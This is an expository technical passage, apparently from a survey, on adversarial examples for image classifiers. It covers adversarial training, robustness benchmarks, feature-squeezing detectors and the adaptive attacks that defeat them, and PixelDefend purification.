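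In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated several ways, besides adversarial training, in which two models can resemble each other. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, combining six backbones (the main network designs), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then tested perturbations of 8/255 on all 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors. The attacks were AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and a Carlini-Wagner attack averaged over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when source and victim shared one property, with the other measured properties held fixed.

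| Shared property | AutoAttack | Averaged Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Only the broad type of network (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Shared data and pretraining affect transfer, as they must if the features explanation is right, and they matter most for the attack that transfers better overall (19.52% against 7.21% on average). Averaging over random changes may remove the parts of a perturbation that exploit one network's details and keep the parts that exploit patterns in the data. The backbone still had a large effect when the data were held fixed, so a network's design probably influences which of those patterns it learns. Mamede and colleagues could not test these explanations directly because they did not measure gradients or representations and trained each detector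 only once.

They also measured how often at least one perturbation would work if the attacker could try many surrogates. They excluded every surrogate that shared the victim's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images, which left 60 to 80 perturbations per image. At least one succeeded on 64.48% of images, averaged over the victims. This is an upper limit for that pool of surrogates, because an attacker would need feedback from the victim to know which perturbation worked. Different surrogates evidently exposed different weaknesses, which would be surprising if all the detectors resembled a single linear classifier.

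## Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples. The trainer perturbs training images to fool the current model, keeps their original labels, and updates the weights so that the model classifies them correctly. The method dates from the paper that named adversarial examples. Early versions protected only against weak attacks, and much of the later work has tried to train on stronger perturbations without using too much computation.

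### Perturbed digits as training data

Szegedy and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples to lower its error on ordinary digits, and reported no test of whether it resisted attack. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the pixels, with a separate pool for each layer. The method was too slow for large experiments because every example required an L-BFGS search.

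FGSM needs only one gradient, which makes it cheap enough to compute new examples at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with a mixed loss:

J̃(x, y) = α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the loss on the FGSM version of the same image. Setting α to 0.5 weighted the two terms equally. On MNIST with an ε of 0.25, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%.

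Adversarial training also made the network more accurate on clean digits, lowering its test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. The error fell further, to an average of 0.782%, after each layer was enlarged from 240 to 1,600 units and the error on perturbed validation digits was used to decide when to stop training. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%.

Two results suggested that the protection was weaker than it looked. The network's average confidence on the perturbed digits it misclassified was still 81.4%. Perturbations computed on the original network also fooled the new one on 19.6% of digits, slightly more than the 17.9% for a direct attack, which is a sign of gradient masking.

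Training a linear model this way needs no attack, because the formula for its worst perturbation is exact and can go straight into the loss. For logistic regression with labels y of +1 and −1, the loss changes from log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b))) to

log(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − y(w · x + b)))

Adversarial training resembles L₁ weight decay, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss as a penalty. But adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss's exponential, so it fades once the model classifies an image by a wide margin, while the weight decay penalty remains. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained maxout networks with an ε of 0.25, whereas an L₁ penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer left more than 5% error on the training set.

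### Half of every batch

Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, with Inception v3 and 50 machines. After 10,000 steps on clean images only, each training step worked as follows:

1. Take a batch of 32 images.
2. Draw a separate ε for each of 16 of them, between 0 and 16 brightness levels, with small values more likely.
3. Replace those 16 images with versions perturbed by a single gradient step towards the class that the current network considers least likely.
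4. Update the weights, counting each perturbed image 0.3 times as much as a clean one.

The perturbed images therefore made up half of the batch but only 23% of the total weight in the loss (4.8 out of 20.8). Choosing ε at random mattered because networks trained at a single ε resisted only perturbations of that size. Clean and perturbed images had to share a batch because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values by their average and spread over the batch.

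Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. The next table compares the accuracy of the ordinary and adversarially trained networks under three attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary, ε = 2 | Trained, ε = 2 | Ordinary, ε = 16 | Trained, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 73.5% | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 29.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
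| Basic iterative method | 31.4% | 30.0% | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training on one kind of one-step perturbation protected the network against every other one-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues tried. It gave almost no protection against attacks with many steps, and the basic iterative method did slightly more damage than before. They also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation, lowered clean accuracy and did not make the network robust. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary. Size did help against one-step attacks, with a deeper version losing only 0.6 points of clean accuracy and classifying 74.4% of images correctly at ε = 16.

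Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST but reduced it on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser, which helps a model that overfits a small dataset. ImageNet models still make many errors on their training images, so a regulariser can lower their accuracy.

### Label leaking

In an early version of the experiment, Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM. It classified 88.7% of images perturbed at ε = 8 correctly, compared with 76.6% of clean images.

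FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label. A single step produces a simple pattern that depends on that label, and a network can learn to recognise the pattern instead of the object. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. The effect disappeared when they stepped towards the least likely class, which does not require the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on adversarial images at ε = 8. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied. They recommend computing one-step perturbations from the model's own prediction instead of the true label.

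Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network had also leaked labels, but only for 79 of 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the network misclassified a larger number of other perturbed digits.

### Why one-step training fails

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why a network can pass one-step tests and fail the others. Training is meant to lower the loss on one-step examples by making the network robust, so that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much. But the network's weights also determine the perturbations, so training can instead lower the loss by making the gradient at each image point in a useless direction, which weakens the one-step attack. This is a form of gradient masking.

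For example, suppose an image has one pixel, and the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter, except in a tiny range around the original value, where it rises as the pixel gets darker. FGSM uses only the slope at the original value, so it darkens the pixel by the full ε and ends where the loss is low. An attacker who first moves the pixel by ε/2 in a random direction leaves that range and finds that the loss rises with brightness. If the random move was upwards, a second move of ε/2 along the gradient reaches the brightest permitted value, where the loss is highest.

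Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of distortion in Kurakin and colleagues' network. One step towards the least likely class produced 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained version. They then tested the attack with a random half-step on 10,000 images, with a total perturbation budget of 16/256. The table shows the error rates.

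| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random half-step, then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Adversarial examples made on a surrogate model fooled the adversarially trained network more often than examples made on the network itself. Attacks on the network also worked better when they started with a random half-step than with a half-step along its gradient, so the gradient was a less useful starting direction than a random one.

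Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which alternates between perturbations from the network being trained and perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed. Training cannot weaken the perturbations from the fixed networks. To test the method, they transferred 20 attacks from networks not used in training and recorded the highest error rate. For Inception v3 this was 51.2% with ordinary training, 40.8% with one-step adversarial training and 33.4% with an ensemble that included three fixed networks. For the larger Inception ResNet v2 the figures were 44.4%, 34.5% and 27.0%. Ensemble training lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points for Inception v3 and 0.6 points for Inception ResNet v2.

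The larger network won the first development round of the 2017 NIPS competition, where attackers could not access it, with a score of 95.3% against 89.9% for the runner-up. When attackers had full access, random half-steps and iterative attacks still worked about as well as they did on Kurakin and colleagues' network. An MNIST network trained with the random half-step classified over 90% of digits correctly under the attack it had trained on, but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

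Later researchers call the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10, a network trained with FGSM at 2/255 kept 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. A network trained the same way at 12/255 classified 80.2% of clean images correctly but 0% under attack, so its clean accuracy did not reveal the failure. N-FGSM, a variant that adds random noise before the gradient step, avoided the collapse and reached 30.2% under attack.

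With such safeguards, one-step training can come close to the robustness of multi-step training, which takes more computation. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the best one-step method reached 22.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, against 23.8% for training with ten steps of PGD.

### The min-max objective

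Mądry and colleagues began with what a robust model should achieve and derived the training method from it. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss over images x and labels y:

min_θ E[ J(θ, x, y) ]

An attacker who knows θ can add any perturbation δ from the permitted set S, such as all perturbations that change no pixel by more than ε. The loss the defender has to worry about is therefore the highest one in that set. Putting it in place of the ordinary loss gives

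min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. If the maximum loss for an image is below 0.69, the correct class keeps a probability above one half, so no attack within the budget can change the answer. FGSM training fits the same formula but replaces the true maximum with a one-step estimate. This estimate is good when ε is small, because the loss is then nearly linear within the budget.

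Training also requires a usable slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights. For a smooth loss, Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that you can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and calculate the slope of the loss on the perturbed image in the usual way. A small step against that slope then lowers the maximum. Adversarial training of neural networks does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because functions such as ReLU have corners and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on perturbed images nevertheless fell steadily during training.

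Because PGD can miss the worst perturbation, a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness and not a guarantee.

### One training step, worked through

The two-pixel classifier from the opening section can illustrate a complete step of adversarial training. Its logit for "lit" is 4x₁ − 3x₂, its logit for "dark" is always 1, and the image (0.6, 0.4) is lit. The perturbation budget is 0.05 and the PGD step size is 0.03.

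1. Start at a random point within the budget, such as (0.62, 0.39).
2. Darken the left pixel and brighten the right one by 0.03, as the signs of the gradient indicate. Two steps lead to (0.59, 0.42) and (0.56, 0.45).
3. A third step leads to (0.53, 0.48), which is outside the budget, so clip it to (0.55, 0.45). The classifier outputs "dark", with a loss of 0.77.
4. Keep the label "lit" and calculate the slopes of this loss with respect to the two weights, which are −0.30 and −0.24. A training step of size 1 changes the weights from 4 and −3 to 4.30 and −2.76.

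The loss on the perturbed image falls to 0.63 and the classifier outputs "lit". An ordinary training step on the clean image would have changed the weights to 4.27 and −2.82. The right pixel has nothing to do with the label, so its weight should be zero, and the adversarial step moves it a third further toward zero than the ordinary step would.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against attacks of seven steps, each of two brightness levels, with a budget of eight. This network, described earlier, had 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy was about 8 points below the 95.2% that the same design reached with ordinary training. Their MNIST network, trained with 40 steps and an ε of 0.3, had 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried.

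The gap between the datasets exists partly because MNIST has an easy shortcut that photographs lack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness on MNIST without any adversarial training, because a change of 0.3 cannot move a pure black or white pixel past the midpoint.

Network size also mattered, because separating whole boxes of perturbed images takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary images, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label.

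### Robust accuracy today

Early robustness figures were often too high because researchers tested with weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues mention one paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at an ε of 0.7. No classifier could be that robust, because an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image a uniform grey. The leaderboard RobustBench therefore scores all models with AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD, a search for the smallest successful perturbation, and an attack that uses only queries. According to *RobustBench*, AutoAttack produced lower accuracies than the original publications in almost all cases. Three defences from 2020 with clean accuracies above 90% scored 1.35%, 0.26% and 0.00% on RobustBench.

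The next table shows how results on CIFAR-10 have improved under an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Scaled-up adversarial training, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best model in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

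The last row comes from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, who compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. The best model combines adversarial training with MeanSparse, a change to the network's internal features after training. Progress has slowed, and the newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. MeanSparse models also lead the other three rankings:

| Benchmark and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model, clean accuracy |
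|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L₂ 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Robust accuracy has improved fastest on ImageNet in recent years. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported the best result at the time, with 47.60% robust and 73.76% clean accuracy. But the perturbation budget on ImageNet is only half the one usually used on CIFAR-10, and the best current model still misclassifies more than a third of images under attack.

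The last column overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images, because the best undefended models often have better designs and more training data. Bunzel also matched each robust model with an undefended network of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate than their matches on clean images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points, based on ten models.

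### More data, more computation and a ceiling

Extra training images can greatly increase robust accuracy. In late 2020, a WideResNet-70-16 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 65.87% when trained with additional data, while another trained without it had 57.14%. Researchers have since trained on pictures from image generators.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of the synthetic data. Their formulas showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation, reached 71.59%, about one percentage point more than the 267-million-parameter record holder. Their best model trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for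 every seven synthetic ones, and reached the 73.71% in the table above.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every PGD step needs its own gradient. With ten steps, one training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training the best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. According to the formulas, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited synthetic data of perfect quality. Reaching the estimated human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

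Part of the predicted ceiling on robust accuracy comes from invalid images in the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and GPT-4 label the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best model got wrong. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid because the perturbed image no longer clearly showed its original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. If people labelled all the other test images correctly, their accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

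The three people were all members of the research team, so the 90% figure is a rough estimate. But the result matches an earlier finding that perturbations computed on robust networks fool people more easily than those computed on ordinary networks. As models become more robust, a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255 becomes a less reliable test, because more of the successful attacks change what the picture shows.

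### Outside the trained budget

The min-max objective covers only the perturbations in S, so training does not ensure robustness to others. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an ε of 0.3, and it did well up to that budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. The decline can be more gradual, as when *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) tested a variant of the method under 40 steps of PGD and accuracy fell from 44.8% at 8/255 to 26.6% at 16/255, 14.7% at 32/255 and 8.1% at 64/255.

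Training with a larger perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy. In the 2025 tests of one-step training on CIFAR-10, the method with the best robust accuracy at 12/255 had 32.1% robust accuracy and 71.1% clean accuracy at that budget. The same method had 89.0% clean accuracy when trained at 2/255.

Other kinds of change to the input are harder to defend against, because a larger ε does not cover them. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, rotations and shifts reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network trained against L∞ perturbations to 1%.

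## Detecting perturbed inputs by feature squeezing

Trying to detect perturbed inputs as they arrive takes less computation than adversarial training and doesn't change the model's weights. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued in *Feature Squeezing* that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the excess gives an attacker more ways to perturb them. Squeezing, for instance by storing fewer shades per pixel, turns many slightly different images into the same one. If the classifier's prediction changes a lot after squeezing, the image is probably adversarial.

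A detector can be useful without supplying the correct label. Xu and colleagues give the examples of a drone that returns to base when it detects an attack and an online service that shuts out malicious clients. Detection also helps when attackers can try repeatedly. A malware author needs only one file that gets past the classifier, but with a detector the operator may notice the failed attempts first.

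### Fewer shades and smoother pixels

The simplest squeezer reduces the number of bits per pixel. To store a value v between 0 and 1 in i bits, it calculates

v′ = round(v · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

Squeezing to one bit rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. If an attacker lowers a pixel from 0.9 to 0.6, both values round to 1 and the change disappears. But if the attacker lowers a pixel from 0.7 to 0.4, the value crosses the 0.5 threshold, and squeezing enlarges the change from 0.3 to 1. On MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, the one-bit squeezer lowered clean accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33% and raised accuracy under the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0% to 100%.

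Colour photographs lose too much detail at one bit. At four bits, the permitted values are 17 brightness levels apart, so a change of 8 levels still moves roughly half of the pixel values to a different shade. Across eleven attacks, the four-bit squeezer raised average accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 images from 2% to 45%.

Reducing bit depth does little against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, because those changes easily cross a rounding boundary. Smoothing works better against these attacks. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it, so a lone white speck on a black background disappears. Non-local smoothing searches a wider area for patches that resemble the one around a pixel and averages them, which reduces noise but preserves edges. A 2 by 2 median filter raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 0% to between 76% and 88% under four attacks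 that change few pixels, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%.

Xu and colleagues advise against relying on a squeezer alone. An attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, producing an image that looks plain grey to a person but that one-bit squeezing turns into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. Comparing the predictions before and after squeezing would expose this attack.

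### The detector and its threshold

If g(x) is the list of class probabilities for an image x, the detector's score is

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities for the original and squeezed images, and it ranges from 0 to 2. For example, if a classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 on the original image, but 0.2 and 0.8 on the squeezed one, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. With several squeezers, the detector uses the largest score, because different squeezers undo different perturbations. The drawback is that, for a clean image, the largest score comes from the squeezer that does the most damage.

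The detector rejects an image whose score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold so that at most 5% of a set of clean images exceeded it, which requires no adversarial examples. The threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST and 1.14 on CIFAR-10. At the CIFAR-10 threshold, the detector would reject the image in the example. That threshold is high because squeezing also substantially changes the prediction on some clean photographs.

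The detector was tested against eleven attacks, although one did not work properly on MNIST and two needed too much memory on ImageNet. The attackers had full access to the classifier but ignored the detector.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Successful adversarial examples detected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit, median | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit, median, non-local | 84.53% | 4.93% |
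| ImageNet | 5-bit, median, non-local | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The average detection rate hides large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the Carlini-Wagner examples but only 21% of those from FGSM and 55% of those from the basic iterative method, which are older and simpler attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected that the simpler attacks escaped because their perturbations were larger. Detection also fell, to 62% of successful examples, when they allowed the detector to reject only 1.28% of clean CIFAR-10 images instead of 4.93%.

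### Attackers who know the defence

These tests leave out adaptive attacks, which a defender should worry about most. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model, the stated rules about what the attacker may know and change. If the defender then modifies the defence, the attacker may adapt again. The paper also recommends running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if it survives all of them. If two attacks each fool a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% against either attack alone but 0% when both are counted.

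Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee success against an adaptive attacker, who needs an image that the classifier gets wrong both before and after squeezing, but they expected such images to be much harder to find. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found one for every test image they tried.

Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. He and colleagues therefore ran the Carlini-Wagner optimiser on the classifier without rounding, and checked at each step whether the rounded version of the current image also fooled it. They restarted from several random points and kept the closest success. To beat the whole detector, they:

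1. ran two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on its median-filtered version;
2. followed the gradients of both copies equally;
3. calculated the detector's score with the rounded version included, and kept only images that scored below the threshold.

On MNIST, the average L₂ perturbation rose from 1.38 without a defence to 4.76 with the full detector. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.214 to 0.601. With the detector, the typical change per value was about 3 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, which is very hard to see, and about 43 on MNIST, so He and colleagues' description of the MNIST perturbation as "very small" understates it. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images also had a lower average score than clean ones (0.168 against 0.225), so no threshold on this score could have separated them well.

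Smoothing alone did not help. On MNIST, the attack needed a perturbation of 1.29 against a 3 by 3 median filter, slightly less than with no defence. Combining squeezers did not reliably help either. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average perturbation of 0.945 to beat three-bit rounding alone, more than it needed to beat the full detector. An image that passes the full detector almost always fools the classifier on rounded inputs too, so the search against rounding alone had probably missed closer examples.

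The attack by He and colleagues targeted an earlier version of the detector, which used a threshold of 0.3076 on MNIST. Xu and colleagues reran the attack against their final version, which had a threshold of 0.0029 and a more accurate classifier. It succeeded on 68% of digits when any wrong answer counted, and on 44% or 24%, depending on the target label, when the attacker had to produce a particular one. The perturbations were often conspicuous, and the largest pixel change in each image averaged about 0.8 to 0.9.

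When they clipped the changes to 0.3, the success rates fell to 1% and 0%. But clipping a finished perturbation removes part of what made it work, so these rates probably understate how often an attack designed for a budget of 0.3 could succeed. They also randomised the one-bit cut-off, which lowered the unclipped success rates to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who optimised against three cut-offs at once raised them to 47%, 35% and 29%, but with even larger perturbations.

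### Stronger settings of ordinary attacks

An attacker may not need to optimise against the detector. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) used three known attacks at stronger settings. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with a larger confidence margin κ (Xu and colleagues had used 10) and the basic iterative method with a larger ε. They also used EAD, which adds an L₁ penalty to the Carlini-Wagner attack and so concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

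The table shows untargeted attacks on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 detectors. Success means that the classifier errs and the detector accepts the image.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST average L₂ | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 average L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 32% | 0.27 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 (MNIST) or 70 (CIFAR-10) | 87% | 3.59 | 100% | 2.83 |
| EAD, κ = 40 (MNIST) or 70 (CIFAR-10) | 97% | 3.80 | 100% | 2.67 |
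| Basic iterative method, larger ε | 100% | 10.17 | 100% | 1.83 |
| Optimised against an earlier detector (He and colleagues) | 100% | 4.76 | 100% | 0.60 |

A confident mistake is more likely to survive squeezing, just as confident examples transferred better to distilled networks. Because these attacks did not use the detector's score, they needed larger perturbations, three to five times as large as He and colleagues' on CIFAR-10. Sharma and Chen consider most of the resulting images only minimally distorted, but they concede that the basic iterative method visibly damaged the MNIST digits, changing some pixels by 0.9, almost the full range from black to white.

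### Why detection is not an easier problem

Other detectors had similar problems. He and colleagues combined three CIFAR-10 detectors from different teams and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. This raised the average L₂ perturbation needed for a successful attack only from 0.11 to 0.18, partly because adversarial examples transferred between detectors. Examples built to evade one detector evaded another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

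Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, later broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Detection looks easier than classification, because the model may refuse to answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is small if computation is no object. Take a classifier with a detector that, for a given image x, answers correctly on x itself and either rejects or correctly classifies everything within a distance ε. It can serve as an ordinary classifier that withstands perturbations up to ε/2:

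1. Run it on the perturbed input. If it gives an answer, return that answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 of the input for any image that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because the original image x lies within ε/2 of the perturbed input and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must be correct.

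The search is far too slow to use in practice, but the proof can be used to check published claims. A detector that handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, while the best classifier known at the time, without extra data, reached about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, which none of their designers had claimed. A slow classifier might in principle be that good, but Tramèr considers it unlikely because the evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by data than by computation, and his construction needs no additional data.

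### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) still lists checks based on bit reduction and smoothing among the main kinds of detector. Their later paper, *Learning to Verify* (2026), tests a different design against attackers who know how it works. A second network, the verifier, receives the same image, and the system rejects it if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. The verifier trains on examples designed to fool both networks.

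With an L∞ budget of 8/255 and about 5% of clean images rejected, 51% to 57% of successful adversarial examples got past the verifier on three datasets. Four detectors based on the classifier's confidence or internal features let through 97% to 100%. The verifier's protection carried over poorly to L₂ perturbations, which it had not trained on. With an L₂ budget of 3.0, about 95% got past on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 38% on the third dataset, STL-10. That budget is large, since changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L₂ size of only 1.7.

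Testing queries in groups makes evasion harder. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent queries with a set of clean images. It tests whether the classifier's internal features are unusually spread out or respond unusually to random noise. Under an attack that also minimised the test statistic, it flagged 82% of batches of ten adversarial images and all batches of 30. Under an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack, it flagged 45% of batches of 50, while a 2025 detector that examines one image at a time detected nothing.

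Those batches contained only adversarial images. When adversarial images made up 10% of a batch of 50, the test flagged 65% of batches. At 2%, its detection rate was only slightly above its false-alarm rate, even with 1,000 queries. The test also flags harmless changes in the kind of images users send.

Detectors that examine single images can also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 queries are adversarial and feature squeezing performs as it did on CIFAR-10. It catches about 8 of the 10 and rejects about 49 clean images, so only about one alarm in seven is real. This is true even if the attackers know nothing about the defence.

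Attacks are easier to detect when they require many queries. Attackers without a surrogate may send tens of thousands of nearly identical images while searching for a perturbation. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, look for runs of similar queries, then check whether the probabilities the model returns depend on those it returned earlier. This distinguishes an attack from a surveillance camera, which also sends similar images but doesn't choose each one based on the model's last answer. They report that the detector caught every attack sequence from four standard methods, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, and withstood an adaptive attack that had defeated earlier systems of this kind. The detector is not designed for transfer attacks, which may send the victim model only one image.

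## Cleaning inputs before classification

A purifier cleans every image instead of rejecting some, as a detector does, and gives only the cleaned version to the classifier. In principle, one purifier could protect any classifier against any small perturbation, without adversarial training. Two well-known purifiers from 2017 did very well in their designers' tests, but both failed once attackers took the purifier into account.

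### PixelDefend

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial images, although very close to clean ones, mostly have a low probability under the distribution that the training images came from. Few training examples come from these low-probability regions, so a classifier errs there, much as a network trained on MNIST digits would err on photographs of house numbers.

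Checking this requires a model that assigns a probability to any image. Song and colleagues used PixelCNN, a generative model, which learns the distribution of its training data and can produce new examples. It goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from all the values before it, so the probability of the whole image is a product:

p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

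A PixelCNN trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images consistently assigned lower probabilities to images after perturbations of at most 8 brightness levels. The perturbations were computed on a separate ResNet classifier.

They turned this into a test by ranking each new image against the N training images by probability. If T training images are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). With 50,000 training images, an image that outranks only 99 of them has a p-value of about 0.002. Clean test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while those of perturbed images clustered near 0. The Carlini-Wagner attack's smaller perturbations were harder to detect.

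Random noise of the same size also made images improbable, yet the ResNet classified 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with none of those perturbed by the basic iterative method. Low probability alone therefore doesn't cause the errors. Song and colleagues attributed the difference to a bias that many neural networks share.

PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a distance ε_defend of the input:

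maximise p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

No practical method solves this exactly, and a gradient-based optimiser usually ended at a less probable image than the one it was meant to improve. Song and colleagues therefore chose the values greedily, one at a time:

1. Take the next colour value, starting at the top left.
2. List the permitted values, which are those within ε_defend of the original and between 0 and 255.
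3. Calculate the probability of each permitted value with PixelCNN, given the purified values so far.
4. Keep the most probable one and move on.

With an ε_defend of 16, a value of 140 may become anything from 124 to 156. If PixelCNN gives 131 the highest probability in that range, the value becomes 131. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of five attacks, with ε_defend always at 16.

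| Classifier | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 92% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend | 85–88% | 71% | 46% | 24% |
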